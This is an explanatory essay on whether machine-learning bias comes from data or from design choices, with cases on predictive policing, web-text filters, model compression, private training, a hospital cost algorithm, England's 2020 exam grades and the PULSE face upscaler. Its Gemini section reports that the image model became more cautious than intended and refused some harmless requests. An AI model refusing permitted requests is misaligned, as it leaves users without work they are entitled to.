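Once a system is in use, its decisions affect what data its owners collect next. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer sees the work only of people it hires. So if a model wrongly rejects a group, its owners collect few examples that could correct the error.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this problem in software that tells police where to patrol. In their model, an urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, with a different colour for each of two areas, A and B. A ball drawn at random decides where the only officer goes that day, and then returns to the urn. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the numbers of balls and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ for the chances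 of finding a crime, the probability that the next new ball belongs to A is

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A+n_B\lambda_B}$$

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the rates cancel out and new records are divided between the areas in the same proportion as the old ones, so the software never detects that the areas are alike. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer will eventually patrol only B.

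The eventual outcome can take a very long time to appear. If the urn starts with equal numbers, the records for B have to grow about 2,000-fold on the model's average path before B gets twice as many patrols as A. Over any realistic period, an imbalance in the old records would matter more than a one-percentage-point difference in crime.

The drift is faster when crime rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug crime and letting old records gradually expire. The district with more crime should have received 57% of patrols, but within 1,000 days the model was sending nearly all of them there. Including crime reports from residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

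One remedy is to discard a share of each area's crime records equal to its share of patrol time. If police spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. When crime rates are equal, the software adds records from both areas at the same rate, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In simulations of this method, patrols settled around the correct split.

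The remedy assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, so it would not correct for police who stop one group more readily than another. The researchers also did not test it on real patrols. But the model shows why more data from the same loop may not correct the error. Police would need records that their own predictions had not shaped, which they could get by assigning some patrols at random.

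### Filters on web text

Developers of language models discard web pages they consider offensive or low-quality, which can leave too few examples from some groups. The makers of C4 removed every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled for a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on tweets to estimate the dialect of each page. The blocklist had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English.

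Much of the discarded text was harmless. In a large sample of the discarded pages, only 31% fell into clusters of mostly sexual content, and other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. The list was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity.

The blocklist accounts for only part of the shortage. Deas and colleagues found African American English in 0.11% of C4's pages without the blocklist and 0.07% with it, so the dialect was very rare even before the blocklist was applied. Across 12 open collections, they found shares as low as 0.007%. They tested 16 newer automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans.

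These shares are rough, because the dialect detector makes many mistakes. When native speakers read pages it had picked out from C4, they found no features of the dialect in more than half of them. Some were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Of the texts that did have the features, the readers thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. More web text of this kind would raise the count without giving a model much natural speech. Transcripts of conversations would be more useful, but few are available online.

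Different filters remove text about different people. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A quality filter that favoured pages similar to those recommended on Reddit instead removed a larger share of mentions of Western men (44.6%) than of Western women (33.1%).

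In their 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues found that the same blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. This comparison covered only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so the percentages don't describe all web text. Two students who read 500 sentences from the audit would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure may not apply to filtered text in general, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

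Quality filters may matter more than toxicity filters for some groups. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some quality filters keep text that resembles a reference collection, which works against minority dialects. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, found that how well a language model fit slang terms was related to the terms' quality scores but not significantly to their toxicity scores.

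These studies measured what filters remove, but most did not test how much worse the resulting models work for the affected groups. Outsiders also cannot easily check the leading commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, did not mention any filtering of harmful text.

Developers could easily recover some of the missing text by dropping a blocklist, but they would still need a way to remove abuse without removing the dialect. The native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues judged more of the unfiltered text to be inappropriate or stereotyped.

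## How can design choices create bias when the data stay the same?

To test whether a design choice contributes to a bias, engineers can keep the training examples the same, change only that choice, and measure the gap between groups again. If the gap changes by more than chance would explain, the choice affects it. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs of the same design can produce different gaps. A careful experiment therefore trains each design many times.

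Even if changing the design reduces bias, the data may also contribute to it. For instance, a design may handle scarce examples badly, in which case either more examples or a different design would narrow the gap between groups.

In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, the best-known case for looking at design, Hooker (2021) argues against the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises her practical argument. To repair the data, builders must know in advance which sensitive attributes cause harm, and they need complete and reliable labels for them. They rarely have either the knowledge or the labels. Changing the design can be less work than collecting comprehensive data, although builders still need some group labels in their test set to check whether the new design helped.

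### Minimising the average error

The earlier example, in which illness begins at different test scores in two groups, showed how minimising the average error can favour the larger group. Stinson points out that builders often assume the goal is average accuracy, although they could choose another. One of her examples is k-means, a standard method that sorts data into a chosen number of clusters so that the points lie as close as possible to the centres of their clusters. If the data consist of a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off, k-means with two clusters can put both centres in the large group.

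The same thing can happen when a planner chooses sites for two clinics. Suppose 45 people live at kilometre 0 of a road, 45 at kilometre 10 and ten at kilometre 20. Building the clinics at kilometres 0 and 10 keeps total travel to a minimum of 100 km, all of it travelled by the ten people at the far end. Moving the second clinic to kilometre 15 would halve their journeys to 5 km each, but the people at kilometre 10 would then travel 5 km too, raising the total to 275 km. The planner has complete and correct data in both cases, and only the goal differs. Ghadiri and colleagues, whose work Stinson describes, changed the goal of k-means and obtained a version that gives each group its own centre.

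A model can perform worse on one group even when that group is as large as the others. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes experiments in which a model learned an easy group and a difficult group together. Even with balanced data, the performance gap between the groups was larger than when each had its own model. The size of the gap depended on the architecture, the number of weights and the length of training. The paper also reports a larger gap than expected between racial groups when a model estimated age from faces.

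Even stopping training early affected the gap. Engineers often stop when results on held-out examples no longer improve, which saves time and keeps the model from memorising its training data. But if a model learns the easy group first, the average result may level off while results for the difficult group could still improve. Hooker also includes training length among the choices that can affect accuracy for underrepresented groups.

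### Compression

Large neural networks need a lot of memory, so developers compress them to run on phones and other small devices. Pruning removes the weights that seem least important, and quantisation stores each weight with less precision. Developers usually check that overall accuracy has barely changed.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, also checked results for separate groups. They trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, then trained versions that gradually lost between 30% and 99% of their weights, with 30 models at each level. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%.

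The table shows how each group's errors changed at that level. The figures after pruning are calculated from the relative increases that Hooker and colleagues report.

| Group | False positive rate before | After | False negative rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.9% | 1.4% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Women | 4.1% | 4.4% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| Younger people | 2.6% | 2.7% | 21.4% | 28.6% |
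| Older people | 3.2% | 4.3% | 24.5% | 33.1% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise that the false positive rate rose by 49.5% for men and only 6.3% for women. Those are relative increases, and the rate for men was still much lower than the rate for women. The false negative rate rose more for women, so the effect on the gap between the sexes depends on the type of error. The result for age is clearer because both kinds of error rose more for older people. Their overall error rate rose from 5.7% to 7.8%, while the rate for younger people rose from 5.2% to 6.2%. The gap grew from 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, although overall accuracy barely changed.

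The table also shows that an average can hide a high error rate for a rare combination of traits. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. Even before pruning, the network missed 63% of the blond men, yet it classified about 98% of all men correctly because most of them were not blond. Hooker and colleagues think that compression sacrifices accuracy on rare features to preserve overall accuracy. A likely reason is that weights useful for only a few examples stay small during training, and this pruning method removes the smallest weights.

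Quantisation did much less damage than removing weights. With weights stored in eight bits, overall accuracy was 94.65%, and the models' most common prediction changed for about 400 images, compared with 5,057 when 95% of the weights were removed.

Later work on language models found a similar difference between the two methods. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compressed two sizes each of Llama 2, an openly available language model, and Tülu 2, a version trained further to follow instructions. They used four kinds of pruning and three of quantisation. One of their tests gives a model two names and an occupation, with no clue about who does the job, and asks which person is more likely to do it. A model that keeps choosing the man as the programmer is relying on a stereotype.

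Quantisation to half or a quarter of the original size mostly preserved the models' existing biases. Pruning usually left stereotyped answers as common as before or made them more common. With heavier pruning, the effects on different religious, national and ethnic groups diverged with no clear pattern, so an average over all groups could hide harm to one of them. The models also got many more questions wrong, so some of the increase in biased answers may come from a general loss of accuracy.

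Heavily pruned models scored better on measures of offensive language because they produced broken English, which the scoring software often classified as harmless. A developer who looked only at that score might conclude that pruning had made the model safer.

These models date from 2023, and current ones may respond differently to compression. But a developer who has tested the full model for bias probably still needs to test the compressed version, especially after pruning.

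### Private training

Differential privacy is a guarantee that a trained model reveals little about any one example in its training data. For a training procedure $M$, two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one example, and any set $O$ of possible results, the guarantee is

$$\Pr[M(d)\in O]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in O]+\delta$$

Smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ give more privacy. To provide the privacy guarantee, developers have to limit how much any single example can influence the model. This is a problem for small groups, because the model has only a few examples of them to learn from.

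The usual method repeats four steps:

1. The software takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, a list of the changes to the weights that would reduce the loss on that example. The gradient tends to be longer when the model is doing badly on the example.
2. It shortens, or clips, every gradient longer than a limit $S$ to exactly that length.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise to the total.
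4. It divides the result by the number of examples in the batch and adjusts the weights accordingly.

With $g_i$ for the gradient of example $i$ and $b$ for the number of examples in the batch, the average that drives each adjustment is

$$\frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{S}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\text{noise}\right)$$

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed how these steps affect a rare class in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They cut the number of 8s in a standard collection of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500, while the other digits kept about 6,000 examples each. A batch of 256 images then held two or three 8s and about 28 of each common digit. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a length of about 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the common digits.

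A batch might contain 28 examples of the digit 2, with gradients of length 3, and two of the digit 8, with gradients of length 12. If all gradients for the same digit point in the same direction, the 2s pull on the weights with a total strength of 84 and the 8s with a strength of 24. Clipping every gradient to a length of at most 1 reduces these pulls to 28 and 2, because it removes the extra length that had partly made up for the small number of 8s. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction, which is small compared with the 2s' pull of 28 but not with the 8s' pull of 2.

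Accuracy on the 8s fell from 97% with ordinary training to 77% with private training, while accuracy on the 2s fell only from 99% to 98%. With either clipping or noise alone, accuracy on the 8s was 93%, so most of the drop came from combining them. Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but weakened privacy.

The same pattern appeared in tests on data about people. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. Private training also reduced accuracy more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in standard English. The tweet experiment is weaker evidence about real software because the researchers made the task easier by adding a telltale emoji to most tweets.

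A group's size only partly explained how much private training harmed the model's accuracy on it. When the researchers trained a model on wildlife photographs, private training did little harm to its accuracy on reptiles, although there were relatively few of them. Complexity also matters, because the model has more to learn about a group whose examples vary more.

Engineers normally help a small group by giving its examples extra weight. That doesn't work directly with this kind of private training, because the extra weight can let an example influence the model more than the privacy guarantee allows. A hospital protecting its patients' records may therefore have to choose between weaker privacy, worse results for small groups, and the cost of collecting more examples from them.

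### Architecture

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, tested how much a network's architecture affects the gap between men and women in face recognition. They trained 29 architectures on two collections of faces, CelebA and VGGFace2, with men and women equally represented. They also varied the loss function, the procedure for adjusting the weights and the size of each adjustment, which gave 355 training runs.

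For each test photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the model judged more similar to it than the nearest picture of the same person. This count is the photograph's rank, and a rank of zero means that the model picked the right person. The rank disparity is the difference between the average ranks for men and women:

$$\left|\,\overline{\text{rank}}_{\text{men}}-\overline{\text{rank}}_{\text{women}}\,\right|$$

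If the average rank is 1 for men and 3 for women, the disparity is 2. It would also be 2 if the averages were reversed, so the measure shows the size of the gap but not which sex is disadvantaged.

Accuracy was a poor guide to fairness. Among models with an error rate below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The most accurate models on VGGFace2 had small disparities, but some of the most accurate on CelebA did not. A developer who chooses the most accurate network may therefore get a larger disparity than necessary.

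Dooley and colleagues then used software to search for designs with both low error and low disparity. They started from the Dual Path Network, the architecture with the lowest error on both collections. Its basic building block has three operations in a row, and the researchers allowed nine options for each, or 729 combinations. The search also varied the loss function and other training settings.

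On CelebA, the networks the search found beat every standard network of similar accuracy on both measures. The improvement was smaller on VGGFace2, where the new network had a lower disparity than the ordinary Dual Path Network (0.23 compared with 0.27) but a slightly higher error rate (3.66% compared with 3.56%). The new networks also had smaller gaps between racial groups and between age groups on two other datasets, even though the search had considered only gender.

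To look for a reason for the smaller gap, the researchers trained a second model to guess a person's gender from the network's internal representation of the face. It guessed correctly 70% of the time from the final layer of the new VGGFace2 network, compared with 86% to 91% for three ordinary Dual Path Networks. The new network seems to rely less on gender to tell people apart, although this doesn't prove that the lower reliance caused the smaller gap.

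Dooley and colleagues' conclusion that bias is inherent in the architectures is too strong. Their runs changed the training settings as well as the architecture, and the results for some architectures varied a lot when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. They also cite earlier work in which untrained networks with random weights showed gaps like those of trained networks, but such gaps could come from the test photographs, for example if pictures of one sex varied more in hairstyle.

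The experiment shows that design can change a gap between groups when the training images stay the same. We don't know how far the result applies to police searches, because the experiment mainly compared men and women in photographs of celebrities.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

The choice of target variable can matter more than any detail of the network. The standard example is an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm using its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records.

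The programme gave people with complex illnesses more attention from nurses and doctors. The algorithm scored patients from the previous year's insurance claims, and its inputs did not include race. It automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year.

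The algorithm predicted the cost of care about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

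Cost was a poor measure of illness because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage was not the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, childcare and work, and to discrimination by doctors and patients' distrust of them. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted cost perfectly would still underestimate how ill Black patients were.

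The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which a hospital could not know in advance, so it is a better guide to the size of the problem than to what a new model could achieve.

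A second experiment comes closer to testing the effect of design. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same patients with the same inputs, and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

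The labels changed along with the target, but choosing the target was still a design choice because the hospital's records already contained both costs and diagnoses. The developers had reasons to predict cost. The programme was partly meant to save money, and other developers in the industry, including non-profit hospitals, also predicted cost. But the programme worked mainly by preventing medical crises, so predicting illness or avoidable emergency costs would have matched its purpose more closely.

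Doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked people at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The choice of inputs can also change the outcome. In 2020 the American lender Upstart agreed to an investigation of its credit model after the civil rights organisation NAACP raised concerns about inputs related to education, such as an applicant's college. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Emily Black, Rakshit Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the investigators confirmed a difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants, then built models from different subsets of the inputs. One of these models had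 a smaller racial gap but predicted somewhat less well. The search took so long that Upstart updated its own model before the investigators finished.

### England's exam grades in 2020

Rules that people write by hand can have the same effect as a badly chosen target. On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of covid-19. Students were to receive the grade they would most likely have achieved, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, a report by the exam regulator Ofqual. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. A statistical model then adjusted the grades to keep standards in line with earlier years.

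The model relied heavily on each school's past results. Stinson explains that if a school had never produced an A*, the highest A-level grade, the model could not give one to any of its students. If 5% of a school's students had failed a subject in earlier years and 40 took it in 2020, the two students their teachers ranked lowest would fail, however good their work was. Such a model may predict a school's overall results quite well but be badly wrong about an outstanding student at a weak school.

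According to Stinson, grades rose on average at private schools and fell at state schools in poor areas. Some students dropped from an A* to a C and lost university places. She attributes the bias to the model, which tied individual students too closely to their school's record. She does not blame the data, since the records covered every school and exam results are arguably less biased than teachers' grades.

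A sensible statistical rule may have added to the inequality. Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight where few students took a subject, because results in small groups vary more from year to year. But teachers' grades tended to be generous, so students in small classes had a better chance of keeping a high grade. Private schools generally have smaller classes, so the rule probably gave their students an unintended advantage. The model also did not account for whether a school's results had been improving.

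After protests, students received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The students, school records and teachers' assessments had not changed, but the new rule produced different results. It removed the downgrades, but it also raised grades overall and kept any prejudice in the teachers' judgements.

### Instructions added after training

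Developers can also change a finished model's output by adding instructions that the user does not see. For example, an image generator may show mostly men when someone asks for a chief executive. An instruction to vary the people shown would change that without new training data.

Such a correction can go too far. In February 2024, Google's Gemini gave users who asked for historical scenes pictures of Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. In a post titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong*, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

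"Tuning" can mean further training as well as added instructions, so Raghavan's account does not show exactly where the mistake was made. Either way, Google applied a rule designed for requests like "a chief executive" to requests that already implied who should appear. The historical images would have passed a test that measured only the variety of people in the pictures.

### Fairness constraints that make everyone worse off

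Builders can put fairness into the training goal itself, usually by adding a penalty for differences between groups. One common measure compares the share of true positives that a model finds in groups $A$ and $B$:

$$\left|\,\text{true positive rate}_A-\text{true positive rate}_B\,\right|$$

If a model finds 90% of the true positives in one group and 80% in the other, the difference is 10 percentage points. A model that finds 75% in both groups has a difference of zero, although it serves both groups worse. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. A model that labels everyone positive also has a difference of zero.

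Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that this happens in practice, and in a more extreme form. They tested a wide range of existing fairness methods on CelebA. The methods narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women but reduced accuracy for both, with a larger loss for the group that started with higher accuracy.

They attribute this to large image models classifying their training examples almost perfectly, which leaves hardly any gap between groups in the training data for a penalty to correct. The substantial gap appears only on new images. The penalty can still interfere with learning, and a model that has learned less may have more equal results. The same penalty can work as intended for a small model that makes many errors even in training.

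Some methods deliberately worsen a model's treatment of the better-off group. Dooley and colleagues tried one that randomly changes some training labels for the group with higher accuracy. On one of their new CelebA networks, it cut the rank disparity from 2.18 to 0.03 but raised the error rate from 3.25% to 5.20%. On another, the disparity rose from 2.27 to 5.46 and the error rate tripled.

Zietlow and colleagues had more success with artificial training images. Their software blended photographs of people who shared the feature the model was learning to recognise, such as glasses, and made more images for whichever group had the worst results. With 10,000 original images, overall accuracy rose, and accuracy for the worse-off sex rose slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%. But the difference in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at that measure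 would have rejected a model that was more accurate for the worse-off group.

The benefit was much larger when Zietlow and colleagues divided people into four groups, by sex and by whether each person had the feature in question. With 160,000 original images, accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, but overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8% because the model became less accurate for other people. They recommend judging models by the error rate of the group with the worst results, because a method cannot improve that figure merely by harming everyone else.

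## Does bias come mainly from the data or from the design?

PULSE, a program by researchers at Duke University, turns a very blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. After an easy-to-use version went online in June 2020, someone gave it a blurred but recognisable photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced a picture of a white man. It also gave white features to the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020). AI researchers then argued publicly for days about whether the training data or the design was to blame.

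PULSE, a program that enlarges blurred pictures of faces, can't recover the lost detail, so it makes up new detail. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) tested it on pictures of 16 by 16 pixels, which it expanded to 1,024 by 1,024, or 4,096 new pixels for each original one. The program searches the faces that StyleGAN, an image generator from Nvidia, can produce, and stops when it finds one that matches the blurred picture when shrunk to the same size. A huge number of different faces would match.

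### LeCun and his critics

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the data, writing that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" (quoted in The Gradient's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion*, 2020). He said PULSE made everyone look white because StyleGAN had learned from Flickr photographs that mainly showed white people. If exactly the same system were trained on photographs from Senegal, he argued, it would make everyone look African.

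He later listed five causes of bias in machine-learning systems: the data, the features, the architecture, the objective (what the loss function rewards) and the way people deploy the system. But he thought their relative importance had changed. Around 2013 most systems used features that engineers had designed by hand, which he called a primary cause of bias. Deep networks instead learn their own features from raw pixels, which in his view leaves data as the main source. He didn't think choosing one standard kind of network over another would favour particular people, but he accepted that builders who reuse someone else's trained model take on its biases. His preferred remedy was to show the network equal numbers of examples from each category.

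Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades* and then a leader of Google's AI ethics team, replied that bias in datasets does not account for all the harms of these systems. VentureBeat reports that she had just made the same point in a tutorial, saying that fairness is about society as well as data and mathematics. She asked researchers to look at how people use computer vision to marginalise others. Her objection therefore extends beyond data and design to how systems are used, because a face-recognition system that works equally well on everyone can still serve an unjust purpose.

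Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, pointed out that every learning algorithm prefers some patterns to others whatever data it receives, a preference known as inductive bias. LeCun answered that he had meant unfairness between people, not inductive bias. Isbell's stronger argument was that if a network learns all its features, builders can add their own knowledge of a problem only by finding perfect data, and relying on that is itself a design choice. Alex Rubinsteyn similarly argued that LeCun's remedy, equalising the categories during training, changes the algorithm. Maxim Raginsky wanted proof that data was the main source of bias, because a model's behaviour normally depends on how the data, architecture, loss function and training procedure interact.

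El Mahdi El Mhamdi wrote that, even with the whole American population as training data, a loss based on average error would make almost everyone look white, while one based on the median might make more people look Black. He was right that the loss function is a design choice that matters, but his example seems to be backwards. Suppose 80% of people have light skin, scored as 1, and 20% have dark skin, scored as 0. The average is 0.8 and the median is 1, so the median gives the lighter result. PULSE also doesn't average over the possible faces, because Menon and colleagues designed it to avoid the blur that comes from averaging many sharp faces.

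Some of the disagreement was about what "algorithm" means. Stinson notes that the word can refer to a piece of mathematics, which it would be absurd to call racist, or to a whole system in use, which can obviously be biased. She uses it for something in between, a set of rules for a particular task. In that sense, her example of Toronto's online classes is an argument against always repairing the data, because the list of surnames was correct and could only have been "fixed" by changing pupils' names.

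Stinson also describes designs that produce skewed data. Many recommendation services suggest what similar users liked. A new film has no ratings, so the service doesn't recommend it and it gathers few ratings, while films that are already popular gather more. An engineer who later examined the ratings would find a real bias that the recommendation rule had helped to cause.

### The likeliest face and a random one

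In a case like PULSE, the data and the design both affect the result. Suppose 80% of the plausible faces are light-skinned and 20% are dark-skinned, and the blurred picture gives no clue to skin colour. A program that always picks the most likely kind of face never returns a dark-skinned one, while a program that picks at random from the plausible faces (posterior sampling) returns one 20% of the time.

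For 1,000 people in the same proportions, a program that always picks the most likely face gets all 200 dark-skinned people wrong and all 800 light-skinned people right. A program that samples shows 160 of the dark-skinned people as light-skinned and 160 of the light-skinned people as dark-skinned. Sampling makes more mistakes (320 instead of 200), but its output contains the right number of dark-skinned faces. A builder who judged the programs only by overall accuracy would choose the one that produces no dark-skinned faces.

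Usually the picture does give some clue. Suppose it is twice as likely to come from a dark face as from a light one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the face is dark is

$$\frac{0.2\times 2}{0.2\times 2+0.8\times 1}=\frac{1}{3}$$

The most likely face is still light, even though the picture itself is evidence for a dark one. If the data had equal numbers of light and dark faces, the probability of a dark face would be two thirds. The table shows how often each program would return a dark face for such a picture.

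| Training data | Pick the likeliest | Sample at random |
|---|---|---|
| 80% light, 20% dark | 0% | 33% |
| Half light, half dark | 100% | 67% |

Balancing the data raises the figure by 100 percentage points for the program that picks the likeliest face and by 33 for the one that picks a random face. Switching from the likeliest face to a random one raises the figure by 33 points with the skewed data and lowers it by 33 with the balanced data. The effect of changing the data therefore depends on the design, and vice versa, so no fixed share of the bias can be attributed to the data.

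### Cats and dogs

In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) trained one image generator on 20% cats and 80% dogs, and another on 80% cats and 20% dogs. They then shrank test photographs to 8 by 8 pixels and sharpened them again, once with PULSE's search and once with posterior sampling. The test photographs had the same mix of cats and dogs as the training data.

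| Training data | Method | Cats turned into dogs | Dogs turned into cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats | PULSE | 101 of 125 (81%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| 20% cats | Sampling | 70 of 125 (56%) | 59 of 500 (12%) |
| 80% cats | PULSE | 1 of 500 (0.2%) | 123 of 125 (98%) |
| 80% cats | Sampling | 71 of 500 (14%) | 94 of 125 (75%) |

The data determined which animal had the higher error rate, since reversing the proportions reversed the pattern. That supports LeCun's prediction about Senegal. But the design affected the size of the gap. PULSE nearly eliminated whichever animal was in the minority from its output, and changing only the search method cut the gap in error rates from 79 points to 44 with the first generator and from 98 to 61 with the second. A PULSE trained on data from Senegal would probably have the same fault and make white people look African.

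With the first generator, sampling made 129 mistakes in total instead of 111. It also left the minority with a much higher error rate. When the researchers shrank the photographs to a single pixel, which carries almost no information, sampling got 102 cats and 106 dogs wrong. Guessing at random in the training proportions would get about 100 of each wrong, which is 80% of the cats but only 20% of the dogs.

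One might want the program to have equal error rates for both groups and also to return the groups in their true proportions. Jalal and colleagues prove that no method can do both when one group is in the majority and the pictures don't fully distinguish the groups. The reason is simple with 800 light-skinned and 200 dark-skinned people. If the program gets a share $e$ of each group wrong, the number of dark faces it returns is

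$$200-200e+800e=200+600e$$

This equals 200 only if $e$ is zero.

A builder who cares more about equal error rates can give the two groups equal weight and then sample, but must first decide what the groups are. Jalal and colleagues show that a program can't in general equalise error rates both between white and Asian people and among white, South Asian and East Asian people. The main attraction of plain sampling is that it doesn't need a list of groups.

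Jalal and colleagues also compared the two methods on human faces, including Obama's, and sampling preserved the features better. However, sampling used a different image generator from PULSE in that comparison, so the results for cats and dogs are better evidence about the search method.

### The search for a cause in PULSE itself

Menon and colleagues investigated the bias themselves in a revised version of the PULSE paper. They changed which region of StyleGAN's possible faces the program searched and tried many more random starting points, but neither change seemed to affect it.

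PULSE searches for a face that matches the input photo when shrunk. In a test with 100 examples per subgroup, it succeeded for 79.2% of Black people, 83.4% of white people and 90.2% of Latino people. It failed more often on white people than on any group except Black people, so failed searches can't be the main explanation for its bias against people of colour. These success rates don't measure whether the face it found resembled the person.

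Menon and colleagues concluded that PULSE had probably inherited its bias from its generator, StyleGAN. They cite an analysis by Salminen and others in which 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generated were white and 10.1% were Black.

The artist Mario Klingemann disagreed. He used the same StyleGAN with a different search method, and several of his results, published in The Verge, looked less white than PULSE's Obama. A few pictures can't settle the matter, and his account of random starting points conflicts with the test by Menon and colleagues. But Jalal and colleagues' experiment makes it plausible that the search contributed. If the picture held no clue to race, even a perfect sampler using this generator would return a Black face only about one time in ten.

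Design also includes deciding what to test. Menon and colleagues first evaluated PULSE on a standard collection of celebrity faces and noticed the bias only when they used other photographs. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, told The Verge that not testing for this was astounding negligence. Such a test would have let the researchers warn users before the program became popular, though it would not have removed the bias.

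### An experiment with 400 engineers

PULSE is only one program, so Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, offer broader evidence. They tried to measure the causes of bias across many programs by getting about 400 engineers to solve the same problem. Most were taking an advanced machine-learning course, and 60 were freelancers. Each wrote software to predict people's scores on a maths test from biographical details, then applied it to 20,000 new people. The researchers compared the resulting 8.2 million predictions with the real scores.

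They divided the engineers at random into four groups:

- One group received training data with realistic gaps in who was included, so that it overrepresented people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths.
- Another received a representative sample.
- A third received the skewed data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last received the skewed data, the reminder and a short paper, free of jargon, on how to correct for a skewed sample.

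The skewed data caused most of the bias. Better data helped partly because the engineers who received it worked longer and responded more strongly to rewards for good predictions. This extra effort accounted for a third of the benefit.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers who were women, belonged to minorities or scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased software. But two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging predictions from a man's program and a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging predictions from two men's. For example, if two programs each have a typical error of 10 points, the typical error of their average is 7.1 points if their errors are uncorrelated and 8.7 if the correlation is 0.5.

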